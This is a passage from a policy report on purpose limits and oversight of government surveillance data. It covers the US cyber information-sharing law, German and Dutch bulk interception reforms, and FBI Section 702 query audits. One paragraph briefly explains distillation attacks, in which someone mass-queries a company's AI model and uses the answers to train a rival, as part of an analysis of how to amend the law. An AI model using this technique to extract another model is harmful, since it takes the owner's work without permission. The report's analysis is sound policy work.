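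The reports contain much less about non-cyber uses. Congress had asked how many times prosecutors used the data for the listed crimes. Justice Department officials told the auditors that they were not tracking this, and argued that a count was not possible because evidence in a case comes from many sources. According to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), senior prosecutors who review computer intrusion cases could not recall any in which the data was used as evidence.

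That is some evidence of restraint, but it covers only part of what the Act allows. Other prosecutors handle many of the cases involving children, trade secrets and leaks. Investigators could also use an indicator as a lead and prove the case with evidence they gathered later, so the indicator would never appear in court.

### Whether the reviews could have detected creep

The reviewers were best at finding missing rules. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Unclassified Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2021) found that the Commerce Department had no guidance on removing unrelated personal information. Three Defense Department agencies had the same gap, and two of them also had no procedure for telling people their information had been shared. The latest review found every agency's rules sufficient, so the reviews may have helped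 close the gaps. Still, the absence of notices in 2019 and 2020 is weak evidence when some agencies had no procedure for sending them.

The reviewers were much less able to check what happened to the data after it arrived. They relied mainly on interviews and small sets of examples. For the first report, the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2017), they sent the agencies a questionnaire and compiled the answers. For 2024, DHS auditors examined 17 unclassified entries out of more than ten million. If 1% of all entries had contained a problem, a random sample of 17 would have included none of them 84% of the time. The auditors were also checking whether officials had classified the entries correctly and shared them promptly, and those checks would not reveal a forbidden use.

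Records were often missing as well. In the review of 2017 and 2018, some Defense Department agencies had kept no record of the indicators they received. Two reviews later, department officials told the Intelligence Community Inspector General that the volume was too high to track. In the first two reviews, the NSA limited its answers to data from the DHS system because it interpreted the Act as covering only that channel. Agencies also exchange threat information by email, in meetings and through other programs. If the NSA received company data through those channels, those first two reviews would not show it.

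Auditors could not detect function creep because they had neither a log showing who had searched for which indicator and why, nor software that enforced the permitted purposes. The reviews suggest only that the sharing system carried little personal information, which weakens the claim that the Act created a surveillance program. Supporters' claim that the use limits would restrain the government remains untested because nobody measured how agencies used the data.

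### Expiry and renewal

The Act expired on September 30, 2025. Congress has since extended it several times in short-term funding bills and has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest extension runs until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026), so the law was still in force on December 5.

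If the Act lapses, its limits on government use still apply to information the government obtained before the expiry date. Companies that share indicators during the lapse do not get the Act's liability protection, and the limits on government use apparently do not cover those indicators either. One renewal bill from Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, would restore the liability protection retroactively for the 2025 lapse.

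Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. DHS said in 2025 that it had no near-term plans to close its system, even if the Act expired. The system costs about $1 million a month.

Long-term renewal has support from both parties. Peters has two bills that would extend the Act through fiscal 2035, and a House committee unanimously approved a similar bill. In *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, Starks (2026) reported that business groups want a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill, which supporters of Section 702 also hope to use.

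Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked these efforts. He wants the renewal to prohibit officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He is angry that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of DHS that runs the sharing system, tried to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Peters accuses him of confusing the agency with the law, both abbreviated CISA. Paul's complaint does concern function creep, since a cybersecurity agency became involved in disputes over online speech, but the agency did not use the sharing law to do so. Roll Call reported in October that the standoff could leave the decision on renewal to the Congress that takes office in January.

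Congress may also update the Act for AI. Daniel thinks the current definitions could cover much of what companies need to share, but he would add terms for threats such as distillation attacks. In these attacks, someone sends a company's AI model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train a rival model.

This change would affect privacy more than adding another kind of malware would, because the evidence of a distillation attack is customer accounts and the prompts they sent. A company could easily mistake a heavy user for an attacker, and if prompts counted as indicators, it could send that customer's writing to seven federal agencies with protection from lawsuits. Removing the customer's name would not be enough, since language models can often identify people from their writing. Congress could instead limit the new definition to account details and the timing and number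 of requests, which would probably be enough to warn other AI companies.

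## Interception for cyber threats in Germany and the Netherlands

The US sharing law depends on companies choosing to report attacks. Germany and the Netherlands also let their intelligence services copy traffic from internet cables to find attacks for themselves. Both countries give an independent body the power to block an operation, a power the American auditors never had. They differ on when that body steps in and how much it must know.

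### Cyber threats join an old German list

The Article 10 Act has long let Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, scan messages between people in Germany and people abroad, even when it suspects no one in particular. The act is named after the article of the constitution that protects the privacy of telecommunications. It lists the dangers the BND may look for, such as an armed attack on the country. In November 2015 parliament added cyber threats to the list, covering serious malware attacks on computer systems by foreign states, terrorists or international criminals.

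The BND copies raw data from selected transmission routes, and software compares the data with a list of search terms. Staff examine the matches by hand and keep whatever has intelligence value. This is close to what the NSA does on American cables. But the US Justice Department fitted hackers into an existing category in secret memos, whereas the Bundestag, Germany's lower house of parliament, voted for a new one, which people could therefore challenge. GFF's *Article 10 Act* describes how GFF, a Berlin civil liberties group, and Amnesty International filed a constitutional complaint in November 2016. The complainants included a data protection lawyer and people doing human rights work abroad.

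### What the Constitutional Court accepted

Eight years later, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 8 October 2024* (2024) accepted bulk scanning for cyber threats in principle but found the safeguards inadequate. The court gave its main reasons in a press release, *The Federal Intelligence Service's powers to conduct strategic surveillance of international telecommunications* (2024).

The court considered the intrusion especially severe because the BND can scan anyone's communications without specific grounds. It also thought the practice had become far more intrusive since its last major ruling in 1999, because people now communicate much more online and the BND has better tools for analysing those communications. The service can also use formal search terms, which are identifiers such as email addresses. Searching for one person's address among millions of messages comes close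 to tapping that person.

The court weighed this against the danger of cyberattacks, reasoning that an attack on water, energy, transport or health care could do as much harm as an armed attack, which the law had always accepted as grounds for scanning. Because the approval rests on that comparison, it supports scanning for threats to critical systems or to Germany's foreign and security policy, but would not obviously justify scanning for the gangs behind everyday phishing emails.

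The court found four safeguards missing or too weak:

- **Removing domestic messages.** The BND may not scan traffic between people in Germany, but the internet divides messages into packets that travel by many routes. An email from Cologne to Dresden can end up on the same cable as international traffic. The act had no rule on what to do with such messages.
- **Protecting intimate conversations.** The constitution protects a core of private life, such as a confidential talk between spouses. The act did not clearly forbid search terms aimed at such conversations when the person was abroad.
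- **Keeping the logs long enough.** The BND had to delete its records of an operation at the end of the following calendar year. If it logged a search in November 2023 and the operation ran until 2025, the log would be gone before the BND told the person affected.
- **Professional oversight.** The Article 10 Committee, which supervised the scanning, had part-time members, and the act did not require any of them to have experience as a judge. The court wanted a body at least as effective as a court, because people who never learn of the surveillance cannot sue.

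The court let the BND keep using the power until December 31, 2026 at the latest instead of striking it down at once, because a serious threat could develop at very short notice. In the meantime, the BND had to remove domestic messages and stop using search terms aimed at the core of private life, including that of people abroad.

### The rule of fresh collection

The 2024 order concerns how the BND collects data. In an April 2016 judgment on the powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office, Germany's national detective force, the Constitutional Court set out what agencies may do with data they already hold. It turned purpose limitation into a test that an official can apply to a particular file.

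The test lets the agency that collected the data keep using it for the same task and to protect the same interests, even as a lead in a different case. An agency may use the data for a new purpose only if that purpose is important enough that the constitution would allow the data to be collected for it by a comparably intrusive method. The data must also point to something specific worth investigating, but it need not show a danger as concrete as a new surveillance order would require, unless it came from a bugged home or a hacked computer.

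Suppose the BND, while scanning a cable for malware, copies an archive that hackers stole from an engineering firm in Stuttgart, and several officials want to read it.

| In the archive | Who wants to use it | Result under the test |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of the hackers' other servers | The BND's cyber analysts | Allowed, since the agency and the purpose are the same |
| Messages planning to poison a city's water | The police | Allowed, since lives are at stake and the messages describe a specific plan |
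| Invoices that suggest tax evasion | Tax investigators | Forbidden, since the state may not scan cables to find tax evaders |
| Staff chats about a lawful protest | The domestic intelligence service | Forbidden, since a lawful protest is not a danger |

The same problem arose under Section 702 when the data hackers stole included evidence against the victim, and the FBI did not describe a rule for it in 2015. Under the German rule, the permitted uses of data depend on how the state got it, and more intrusive methods allow fewer uses. Tax investigators could use the same invoices if they had found them in an ordinary search of the firm's offices, because the law allows such a search for tax evasion. Later rulings made the rule stricter for intelligence passed to the police, who generally need signs of an emerging, specific danger before they can receive it.

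The rule works only if the file records where the data came from and someone applies the test before opening the archive. Reuse within the original purpose needs no new justification, so a service with a broadly worded task can reuse more data without applying the test.

The court dealt with part of the remaining risk in its *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024), a second case about the Federal Criminal Police Office. Under the judgment, police must in principle delete data once they have closed the case for which they collected it. The court also found the rules on storing data partly unconstitutional, according to its press release, *Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection* (2024). Deletion is the stronger protection because it doesn't depend on anyone applying a test correctly.

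### Analysis as an intrusion of its own

The 2016 test compares one piece of data with one new purpose. It gives less guidance on software that connects thousands of records an agency already holds lawfully. The Constitutional Court addressed this problem in February 2023, in a case about police laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse's police used a platform built on software from the American company Palantir thousands of times a year. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had not used it.

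The court held that automated analysis is a separate intrusion from collecting the data. Linking records can reveal things that no single record contains, and the analysis can include witnesses, victims and other people who are not suspects. The severity depends on the amount and kind of data the software uses and what it may do with them. An open-ended search for suspicious patterns is a more serious intrusion than a query about one licence plate, and self-learning systems add the risk that nobody can explain their results.

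Lawmakers may let police use the tool for less serious matters if they tightly limit its data and methods. If they set almost no limits, they must require police to have signs of a specific danger to something very important, such as a person's life. Hamburg and Hesse had done neither, so the court struck down Hamburg's law and let Hesse's continue under restrictions until the end of September 2023.

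This reasoning distinguishes the defender from the investigator in the earlier university log example without relying on their motives. The defender looks for connections at regular intervals and needs no names, which would count as a mild intrusion. An investigator who asks a language model which students seem likely to join a protest would be using all their records to make predictions about them. That would require a very serious danger, even if the university had collected every line of the log lawfully.

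### How parliament responded

The Bundestag passed a general reform of the intelligence services on November 13, 2026, seven weeks before the court's deadline. The vote was 308 to 190, with 71 abstentions, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). The reform goes far beyond the court's four points. Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt called it a reform of the century, and *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026), from the German legal news service beck-aktuell, gives increased activity by Russian, Chinese and Iranian intelligence as the main reason. Bills passed by the Bundestag go to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, and to the president for signature. The Bundesrat had asked for changes in the autumn, according to *Bundesrat fordert Änderungen am Nachrichtendienst-Gesetz* (2026).

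Two detailed critiques examined the July 2026 draft, which the government and parliament later amended, so some details may have changed. Schantz (2026), *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, is a legal opinion that a former senior ministry official wrote at the request of GFF, which had brought the 2016 complaint. Mihr, Jung and Härting (2026) wrote *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* for the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. Both critiques come from opponents of the draft, but they cite it clause by clause.

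The July draft forbade the BND to collect purely domestic communications, which answers the court's first complaint, but it made exceptions, including one for defending against cyberattacks. Schantz notes that the court's case law contains no such exceptions. The court had demanded a rule on domestic messages because of the cyber power, yet the draft would have let the BND keep some of those messages for cyber defense. The exception has a practical justification, since foreign hackers can rent servers in Germany too. But it would also mean that the BND, a foreign intelligence service, regularly reads traffic inside Germany.

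The cap on how much data the BND may intercept can be too high to have any effect. The old act allowed the BND to divert at most 20% of the capacity of the routes it tapped. The draft set the limit at 15% of the data volume that all telecommunications networks can carry. Mihr and colleagues tested this limit on the Frankfurt internet exchange, which can carry 200 terabits per second but has not exceeded 19.64 in the past five years. Fifteen percent of its capacity is 30 terabits per second, so the BND could copy all the traffic and stay within the limit. The old cap, equivalent to 40 terabits per second, would not have constrained it there either. A cap based on actual traffic would limit how much the BND could copy.

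The old rules also required the BND to examine content as it collected it. The draft would let it store content for six months and search it with terms it learned later. Defenders need this for the same reason they keep old logs, but it means that a message of no interest in January could become of interest in May. Mihr and colleagues add that the draft replaced the closed list of dangers with anything "required" for foreign intelligence. Under the 2016 test, that wording would broaden the original purpose, so more reuse would need no new justification.

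They also object that the draft removed most of the old ban on search terms that single out individuals. The ban already had an exception for connections abroad that no German uses, so they overstate how much it mattered for foreigners. It mattered more for people in Germany, whom the draft would allow the BND to target in exceptional cases, such as a considerable danger to an important interest.

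### AI analysis and the power to act

The draft let the BND use AI applications, including self-learning systems, on its data. The agency could produce personality profiles, predictions about individuals and threat assessments, including some about people with no known link to a threat. The only quality control was random sampling. The government argued that processing data should not need a stronger justification than collecting it, since the power to collect would otherwise be pointless. Schantz replies that the Constitutional Court rejected this view in 2023. He concedes that the court may allow intelligence services a lower threshold than the police, but it required a foreseeable event of a known kind even for a less intrusive tool.

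Schantz proposes applying the fresh collection test to purchases as well, by asking whether the BND could lawfully have collected the same data itself. The draft's explanatory notes mention buying data from commercial brokers in several places, but the draft contained no rule on it. In the American debate over flow records, the Pentagon has argued that no court order is necessary for data that anyone can buy. That argument would fail under the German test, because it would not matter that the data was for sale.

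The reform would also let the BND act on what it learns. The Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) let the service look for dangers from abroad "as long as this does not give rise to operational powers". The BND had wide freedom to listen partly because it had no power to act against anyone. *Verfassungsrechtliches Ballett* (Benamor, 2026) describes the reform as a break with that model, though one that may be easier to justify for the BND's work abroad. *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026) reports that Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, told the Bundestag that the service should be able to shut down the servers of state hacking groups. Once in force, the reform would also let the domestic intelligence service redirect or block data streams during an attack and delete or falsify data used for the attack.

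The July draft would also let the BND delete files that hackers had stolen, without keeping a copy or asking the victim. The BND might then remove the stolen Stuttgart archive from the hackers' server before any other official could misuse it. But if the hackers had wiped the firm's computers, the firm would lose its last copy.

The draft's most far-reaching provision let an automated system decide whether an attack was happening and, when other defenses would not work, respond by deleting data or diverting traffic. The explanatory notes called this a technical necessity, but Schantz considers it irresponsible. Attackers often route traffic through computers they have taken over, perhaps in a hospital, and may hope to provoke a counterattack on the hospital. Identifying who is behind an attack is hard even for human analysts, and a mistake could harm the hospital's patients.

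### A new supervisor

The reform would replace the Article 10 Committee with the Independent Control Council, which already supervises the BND's surveillance of foreigners. The council would oversee all the federal intelligence services and take over from the federal data protection commissioner. Its court-like chamber would grow from six to eight full-time members. Moving oversight to full-time members would address the court's complaint about part-time oversight more directly than the rest of the reform addresses its other complaints.

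Mihr and colleagues doubt that the council would be strong enough. No one would represent the people under surveillance in its proceedings. If a service ignored a council order, the only consequence would be a report to a parliamentary committee that meets in secret. They note that the government planned 37 posts for the council, at €8.86 million a year, and put the domestic service's costs at €269 million a year. The council's first public report would cover 2028 to 2030. Schantz is concerned that the council has many lawyers but little technical expertise, a serious gap if it has to inspect self-learning systems.

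*Ich habe noch nie eine Vorschrift gesehen, die so offensichtlich verfassungswidrig ist* (Leisegang, 2026) reports that several experts at a parliamentary hearing in October called the bill unconstitutional and its oversight inadequate. The title quotes one of them, who had never seen a provision so plainly unconstitutional. Members of the coalition replied that Germany depended too heavily on warnings from foreign services. The Greens partly agreed, and most of them abstained. Konstantin von Notz, a member of the party, wanted a stronger BND but rejected Dobrindt's plans for the domestic service.

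The reform's purposes also grew during the final week. Leisegang and Biselli (2026), in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen*, report that the coalition's amendments would let the domestic service target organised crime. The court had required the reform to tighten one cyber power, but the amended version would also give a second agency a task that had belonged mainly to the police. The expansion was public, so it is not function creep in Koops's sense, although parliament had only three days to consider the amendments between their publication and the vote.

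### The European minimum

Germany and the Netherlands are also subject to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled on bulk interception in two cases on May 25, 2021. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, journalists and campaign groups challenged the British program that Snowden had revealed. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, a Swedish public interest law firm challenged the FRA's cable surveillance.

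The court accepted that states may intercept in bulk and named early detection of cyberattacks as one legitimate reason. It divided the process into four stages, each more intrusive than the last: copying the traffic, applying search terms, having analysts examine the results, and keeping, using or sharing what they find. The court thought that copying traffic and immediately discarding most of it was not an especially serious interference. The German court gave more weight to the scanning itself, since the BND can use it against anyone.

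States need what the Strasbourg court called "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must approve the operation at the outset, when its purpose and scope are being set. That body does not have to be a court, but it must not belong to the government. The state must consider at each stage whether the next step is necessary and proportionate, and independent supervisors must watch the operation and review it afterwards. The court listed eight matters for national law to regulate:

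1. the grounds for authorising bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which the state may intercept a person's communications;
3. the procedure for approval;
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
5. the precautions for sharing it with others;
6. limits on how long interception lasts and how long the material stays in storage;
7. supervision by an independent authority with the power to correct violations;
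8. independent review afterwards, with the power to correct violations.

The European Court of Human Rights found violations in both the British and Swedish systems. In Britain, a minister approved the warrants instead of an independent body, the warrant applications didn't describe the categories of search terms, and analysts could use terms tied to a particular person without prior approval inside the agency. The judges thought well of Sweden's special court, which approved interception in advance, but found the later safeguards inadequate. Swedish law did not require officials to weigh people's privacy before sharing material with foreign services, it lacked a clear rule on destroying some intercepted material, and people had no effective way to obtain a review afterwards.

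The Swedish case points to a risk in the German draft, which Schantz reports allowed the BND to pass unfiltered traffic, including domestic messages, to the armed forces and foreign services. Sound initial approval would not fix a defect in how traffic is shared, because the receiving service could search everything under its own rules.

### The Dutch law on states that hack

The Netherlands made prior review central to its system, then loosened that review for cyber operations. The 2017 intelligence law allowed the general and military intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD, to intercept cable traffic in bulk. Voters rejected the law by 49.4% to 46.5% in an advisory referendum in March 2018, but the government kept it with small changes, and it took effect that May.

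Two bodies oversee the Dutch intelligence services under the 2017 law. The TIB, a commission with three members, reviews a minister's approval before the services can use their most intrusive powers, including hacking and cable interception. If it refuses, the operation cannot start. The CTIVD inspects operations while they run and afterwards, and it handles complaints. Mihr and colleagues note that the services also need permission from the district court in The Hague before they target journalists' communications, a rule the Netherlands adopted after losing two cases at the European Court of Human Rights.

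The services complained that this worked badly against state hackers, who move from server to server to avoid detection. Suppose the AIVD had permission to hack a rented server in Rotterdam that Russian hackers were using, and the hackers then switched to a web shop's server that they had broken into. Under the 2017 rules, the AIVD would have needed a new ministerial approval and a new decision from the TIB. By the time it had both, the hackers could have moved again.

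The temporary law that took effect on July 1, 2024 changes this for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programs aimed at the Netherlands or its interests. The services may add a target's new server to an existing permission without going back to the TIB. The TIB also no longer assesses in advance the technical risks of a hack, such as the chance of crashing the system. The CTIVD now examines both while the operation is running. In exchange, the CTIVD gains the power to order the services to stop and to delete what they have collected. The minister can appeal these orders to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

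The law also gives the services a clearer power to sample cable traffic to find out which streams are worth intercepting, but the samples are not meant for investigating anyone. The TIB still approves both the sampling and bulk interception in advance, so the Dutch system keeps the independent prior approval that the Strasbourg court requires.

Parliament built two more limits into the law. It applies only to hostile states, so an investigation of a criminal gang with no link to a government remains under the 2017 rules. In 2012, by contrast, the NSA sought the power to follow any malicious activity before knowing who was behind it. The Dutch law also expires after four years, so parliament will have to look at it again.

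The law also goes partly beyond its stated subject by setting new rules for bulk datasets, which are large collections of information mostly about people the services have no interest in. In June 2022 the CTIVD upheld a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and ordered the services to destroy five such datasets that they had kept too long. The order worked, but parliament then made it easier to keep similar data lawfully through the temporary law, which lets the services renew the storage period a year at a time, and not only in cyber investigations.

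### When to check

Moving oversight from the TIB to the CTIVD caused a dispute among the overseers. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 because he believed the bill would leave the commission with too little to review. Supporters argued that hacking operations change so quickly that a decision made in advance soon no longer fits the operation. In 2021, an official evaluation of the 2017 law had recommended that the CTIVD's supervision become binding in some cases.

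In the web shop example, the TIB would ask before the hack whether the AIVD could avoid collecting the customers' names and addresses, and it could refuse permission if the answer was poor. The CTIVD can see what the AIVD copied, which the TIB could only guess at. If the AIVD took the customer database without needing it, the CTIVD can order its deletion, but an analyst may already have read it. A prior check therefore protects people better when collecting the data is the main harm. A check during the operation is better at catching a change of purpose, because the new purpose usually appears only after the data arrive.

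Both approaches depend on what reviewers can see. The Dutch committee needs access to the services' systems and enough technical staff to follow an operation as it develops. The German commission could approve search terms in advance, but its part-time members had little time to follow what the BND did with the results. American auditors of the sharing law had time, staff and legal access to the agencies, but learned little because the agencies had not recorded who searched for what.

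Both checks are hardest to apply to automated responses to attacks. If software decides within seconds to divert a hospital's traffic, no commission can approve the decision beforehand and no inspector will be watching. Reviewers can instead approve the system in advance, test it on past attacks, and read its logs afterwards to learn what it did and why. In 2024 the Constitutional Court objected that German law required the BND to delete its logs too soon, and that objection matters even more for such a system.

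## FBI searches of foreign intelligence data: what audits caught and missed

The FBI keeps the kind of log that auditors of the American sharing law lacked. When an agent searches messages collected under Section 702 for an American's name, the software is supposed to record the search and the reason for it. Since 2024, the Justice Department has had to audit every recorded search. Audits and court reviews exposed years of improper searches and led to substantial changes, but they missed an entire category of searches because one feature of the FBI's software did not count them as searches.

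### Searching for an American

A US-person query is a search of already collected intelligence data using an American's name, number, address or other identifier. In the earlier example of a target in Karachi, the agencies also hold the replies of a cousin in Ohio. An FBI agent who searches the bureau's database for the cousin's email address can read those replies without a warrant, although the FBI would have needed a court order to tap the cousin's email directly. The government collected the messages to learn about a foreigner, so using them to learn about an American is a second use.

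According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), each search must be intended to find foreign intelligence and use terms reasonably tailored to that purpose, and the agent must have specific facts suggesting that the data will contain such intelligence. An agent who has learned that the cousin wired money to the target could meet these conditions, but one who is merely curious about the cousin could not.

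From 2009 to 2024, rules approved by the FISA Court also let the FBI search the data for evidence of ordinary crimes. A 2018 law required agents to get a court order before reading the results in some criminal investigations. Germany's fresh collection test would probably have ruled out most such searches, because the state could not have tapped the messages to solve an ordinary crime.

The FBI receives only the messages of targets who are relevant to one of its full national security investigations. In 2024, that was about 3.67% of all targets, or roughly 10,700. The FBI has still searched for Americans far more often than the NSA or the CIA, mainly because its investigations often begin with tips from the American public.

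### The counts

The FBI long resisted publishing how many of these searches it ran. ODNI (2022) gave the first figures, covering the two years to November 2021. The FBI later changed how it counts searches, so the table shows figures from both methods.

| Year to November | Every search counted | Repeated searches counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Fewer than 1,324,057 | — |
| 2021 | Fewer than 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 |
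| 2022 | About 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | — | 57,094 |
| 2024 | — | 5,518 |
| 2025 | — | 7,413 |

The older figures are reported as "fewer than" a given number because the FBI's old method overcounted. A batch query runs many terms at once under a single justification. If one term in a batch of 100 belonged to an American, the FBI counted all 100 as searches about Americans. It also counted a search again each time an agent repeated it.

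The newer method removes the repeats but does not count people, because an agent looking into one person might search for a name, a passport number, a phone number and several email addresses. Comparing totals from the old and new methods can also be misleading. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which sets out the Brennan Center's case against the searches, describes a drop from around 200,000 to 57,094 and notes that the counting method changed in between. Measured the same way in both years, the number fell by about half, from 119,383 to 57,094.

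The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year* (2026) takes its 2025 figure from a letter the FBI sent to Congress. The number of searches was 34% higher than in 2024, an increase that ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) describes as slight. The total was tiny compared with 2021, but it was now rising instead of falling.

### Searches for victims of hacking

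Cyber defense searches account for the peak in 2021. In the first half of that year, the FBI ran several large batches of searches after foreign hackers tried to break into critical infrastructure in the United States. These used about 1.9 million terms connected with possible victims, or 56% of the year's total. ODNI reports that the Justice Department reviewed the batches and found that they followed the rules. Without them, the 2021 total would have been about 1.5 million, or about 13% more than in 2020.

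A senior FBI official told reporters that the bureau had searched the Section 702 data for a pool of potential victims, some of them Americans, according to The Record (2022). Officials did not say whether the hackers worked for the Russian government or a criminal group.

Such a search can help the people it concerns. Suppose the FBI learns that a foreign intelligence service is breaking into water utilities. It could search the hackers' messages for 3,000 of the utilities' email and internet addresses in one batch. A match might show that the hackers have an operator's password, and the FBI could then warn the utility. Under the old counting method, this batch would have added 3,000 to the count even if only one address belonged to an American.

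The 2021 total therefore shows how much a defensive purpose can expand the use of data about people whom nobody suspects of anything, not that agents were snooping on three million Americans. Software that can check 3,000 utility workers could, with only a different justification, check 3,000 donors to a politician.

Searches about victims now make up a smaller share of the total. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet, lists 786 of them in 2025, about one in nine searches, and 3,934 searches about "subjects", the people the FBI is looking into.

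The NSA usually hides Americans' names in its intelligence reports, but other agencies can ask it to reveal them. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities on request in 2025, up from 12,873 in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts to get into American infrastructure.

### Improper searches

For the first several years of the program, reviewers found no significant problems with the FBI's searches. From about 2016, lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, which reviews samples of the searches, found a rising number that broke the rules. They attributed many of these to "fundamental misunderstandings" among FBI staff about when a search was allowed. When searches were run in large batches, one bad search parameter could produce thousands of improper searches.

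In 2018 the FISA Court ruled that the FBI's rules, as its staff applied them, violated Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment. The court objected to repeated improper searches and to the FBI's poor records of which searches concerned Americans. The violations continued on a large scale in 2020 and 2021.

The Brennan Center's briefing *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists baseless FBI searches for protesters of different political views, 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, members of Congress, journalists and political commentators. The Record reports that the FBI also searched the data for information about defendants in the January 6 attack on the Capitol and about the George Floyd protests of 2020.

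FBI agents used a foreign intelligence database to look up people because of their politics or in connection with protests. This is the clearest documented misuse among the American cases so far, and it became known because the FBI kept records and lawyers outside the bureau read them. The improper searches could find only messages that the protesters or donors had exchanged with foreign targets, so they do not disprove the oversight board's 2014 view that Section 702 is a poor tool for repressing dissent.

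### The reforms, one by one

The FBI and Congress changed the search rules in several stages, most of them in response to the court or to the Justice Department.

| Year | Change | What an agent now has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Written reasons | State the facts that justify a search about an American |
| 2021 | New default | Choose to include Section 702 data in a search |
| 2021 | Batch approval | Get extra approval for 100 terms or more |
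| 2021–2022 | Sensitive searches | Get approval before certain searches, such as those involving politicians |
| 2023 | Discipline | Face growing penalties for repeated careless searches |
| 2024 | Renewal law | Get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval for every search about an American |

Changing the default search setting was simple and probably had the largest effect. FBI staff often search many databases at once, and before mid-2021, two of the main search systems included Section 702 data unless the user excluded it. An agent checking a tip about a local fraud could search foreign intelligence messages without thinking about it. The FBI reversed the setting, so agents now have to add the data deliberately.

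Requiring agents to write down their reason for a search makes them think through the facts beforehand and gives auditors something to check afterwards. Without a written reason, an auditor who finds a search for a journalist's phone number has to ask the agent to remember why, perhaps months later.

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, the April 2024 renewal law, made several of the FBI's existing practices mandatory and added new ones. A lawyer must approve every batch of searches, and the deputy director must approve some of the most sensitive searches. Political appointees may not take part in either approval. The FBI must also promptly notify congressional leaders and the member concerned when it searches the data for a member of Congress.

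The 2024 law requires the Justice Department to audit each recorded search about an American within 180 days. It also largely ended searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for emergencies and for "discovery", the government's duty to give defendants relevant evidence. Searches for discovery rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025. ODNI attributes such swings to the mix of court cases, and some of these searches may help defendants.

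The executive branch applies all these rules itself. The supervisors who approve agents' searches also work for the FBI, and the auditors work for the Justice Department, which oversees the FBI. The FISA Court reads reports of violations, but it does not approve individual searches for ordinary foreign intelligence purposes.

### What the fall in numbers can prove

On the newer method, the count fell by 96% between 2021 and 2022. Part of the drop came from the end of the large batches for hacking victims. Even without those 1.9 million terms, searches fell by about 87% on the older method, from roughly 1.5 million to 200,000. The new default and the approval rule for batches both took effect in mid-2021, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed. Monthly searches fell after the changes, which is good evidence that the two together worked.

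The reduction's effect on privacy is less clear. In many of the searches that disappeared, the agent probably had no interest in Section 702 data and got nothing from it. Ending those searches made accidental finds less likely, but it would not have stopped an agent who wanted to read a protester's messages, since that agent could change the setting. The rules on written reasons, approval and discipline address deliberate misuse more directly.

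The next large fall, of 90% between 2023 and 2024, is harder to explain. The discipline rules were new in 2023, Congress passed the renewal law in April 2024, and the court approved the matching FBI procedures that September. Agents may have stopped making proper searches as well as improper ones. ODNI cites "individual caution" as one reason for the low numbers, along with technical and policy controls.

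Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that they were highly concerned about the second possibility, that staff were not running searches they should run and the FBI could miss serious threats as a result. According to Just Security, FBI employees described "audit fatigue", which they blamed on paperwork and the fear of being punished if a search turned out to lack enough justification. The inspector general did not investigate the causes of the decline, so this explanation comes from people the rules constrain. Still, it fits the incentives, since an agent can more easily get into trouble for running a bad search than for failing to run a good one. In cyber defense, a skipped search could mean that the FBI does not warn a hospital about an attack.

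The FBI told Congress that about 38% of its searches returned some Section 702 data in 2024 and 28% in 2025. That is roughly 2,100 successful searches each year. The extra searches in 2025 therefore seem to have found almost nothing more, although the FBI calls the percentages approximate because a repeated search can find messages that an earlier one missed.

### The inspector general's favorable findings

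Congress ordered the inspector general to review the FBI's searches during the first year of the 2024 law. The review, published in October 2025, found that the FBI had made all the required reforms and that improper searches had fallen substantially. It concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be making the widespread improper searches that had been "pervasive just a few years ago". Most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors.

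This is the best evidence that limits on data use can work at an agency with a bad record. The improvement came through methods that other organisations could copy, such as changing a default setting and requiring users to explain their searches.

The reviewers said that one year was too short to conclude that the FBI's problems were over, given its history. They relied on the decisions of the National Security Division's lawyers rather than judging individual searches themselves. Those lawyers audit every search that the FBI labels as concerning an American, but not all of its other searches, so they may miss some that should have carried the label.

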